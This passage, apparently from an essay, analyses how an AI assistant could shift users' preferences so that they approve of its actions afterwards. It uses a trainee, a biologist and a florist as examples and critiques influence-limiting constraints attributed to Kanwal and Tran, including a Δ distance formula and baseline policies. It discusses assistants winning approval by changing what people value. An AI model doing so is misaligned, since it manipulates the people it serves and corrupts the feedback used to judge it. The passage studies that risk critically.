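| The trainee in March | 1 | 6 |
| The trainee after a year of being taught | 1 | 7 |
| The trainee after a year of having code written | 4 | 1 |

If the tolerance is 2, both years pass. A trainee who is taught ends the year caring about skill and glad of the teaching, while one whose code is written for them ends it no longer caring and glad of the free evenings. The measure uses only these end-of-year judgements, so it leaves out the 6 that the trainee in March would have given the second of these years.

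None of this requires deception. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Someone with no view about learning is therefore more likely than the trainee to approve of whatever the assistant did. So people's judgments afterwards are least informative when they had no attitude beforehand.

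Kanwal and Tran anticipate the problem and add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ*t* | π], E[θ*t* | π₀]),

where *d* is a measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ below a maximum at every step, and keep its sum over time within a budget. This could rule out the second year in the table, but it depends on the baseline. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. A tutor would also make the trainee care more about skill, so teaching him would use up little of the budget. Compared with having no assistant at all, the same teaching might count as a large influence.

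The formula can also miss large changes in ambivalent people because it compares averages. Suppose the biologist's interest in programming is 5 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant. If the assistant pushed it to 0 or to 10 with equal probability, the average would still be 5 and Δ would be zero, although she would have changed drastically either way. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would catch this. The cap on Δ also limits the size of a change, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed, so a small enough shift would pass however sudden it was.

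Another of their constraints is that the AI must not increase people's factual errors. That would stop an assistant from telling the trainee that programming skills are worthless, but not from making coding by hand feel slow and pointless, since he could know all the relevant facts and still lose interest.

Two further constraints support different responses to the biologist. The first limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and an assistant could satisfy it by helping her overcome either of her wishes. The second requires the AI to preserve people's options when their preferences are uncertain or conflicted. This suits her better, because she may have good reason to stay divided for now. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are uniquely correct, and they leave the tolerances and the choice of baseline open.

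Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter criterion from Micah Carroll's work on changing preferences, which permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. They object that it would often recommend doing nothing. The florist would probably not get her program, since she might come to wish she had been made to write it herself.

For the trainee, requiring his approval at both ends of the year would be enough. Teaching passes because it scores 1 in March and 1 afterwards, while writing all his code fails because one of its scores is 6. This requirement stops the assistant from winning approval just by changing his mind, but it would also block some changes he would have good reason to welcome.

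The florist has no view in March to check against. Anthropic or OpenAI could learn more about people like her by randomly giving willing users code with or without explanations, then asking six months later whether they were glad of what they got. If both groups were equally glad, their approval would give no reason to prefer either default. The companies would then need another measure, such as how each group coped when a program broke and the assistant wasn't there to fix it.
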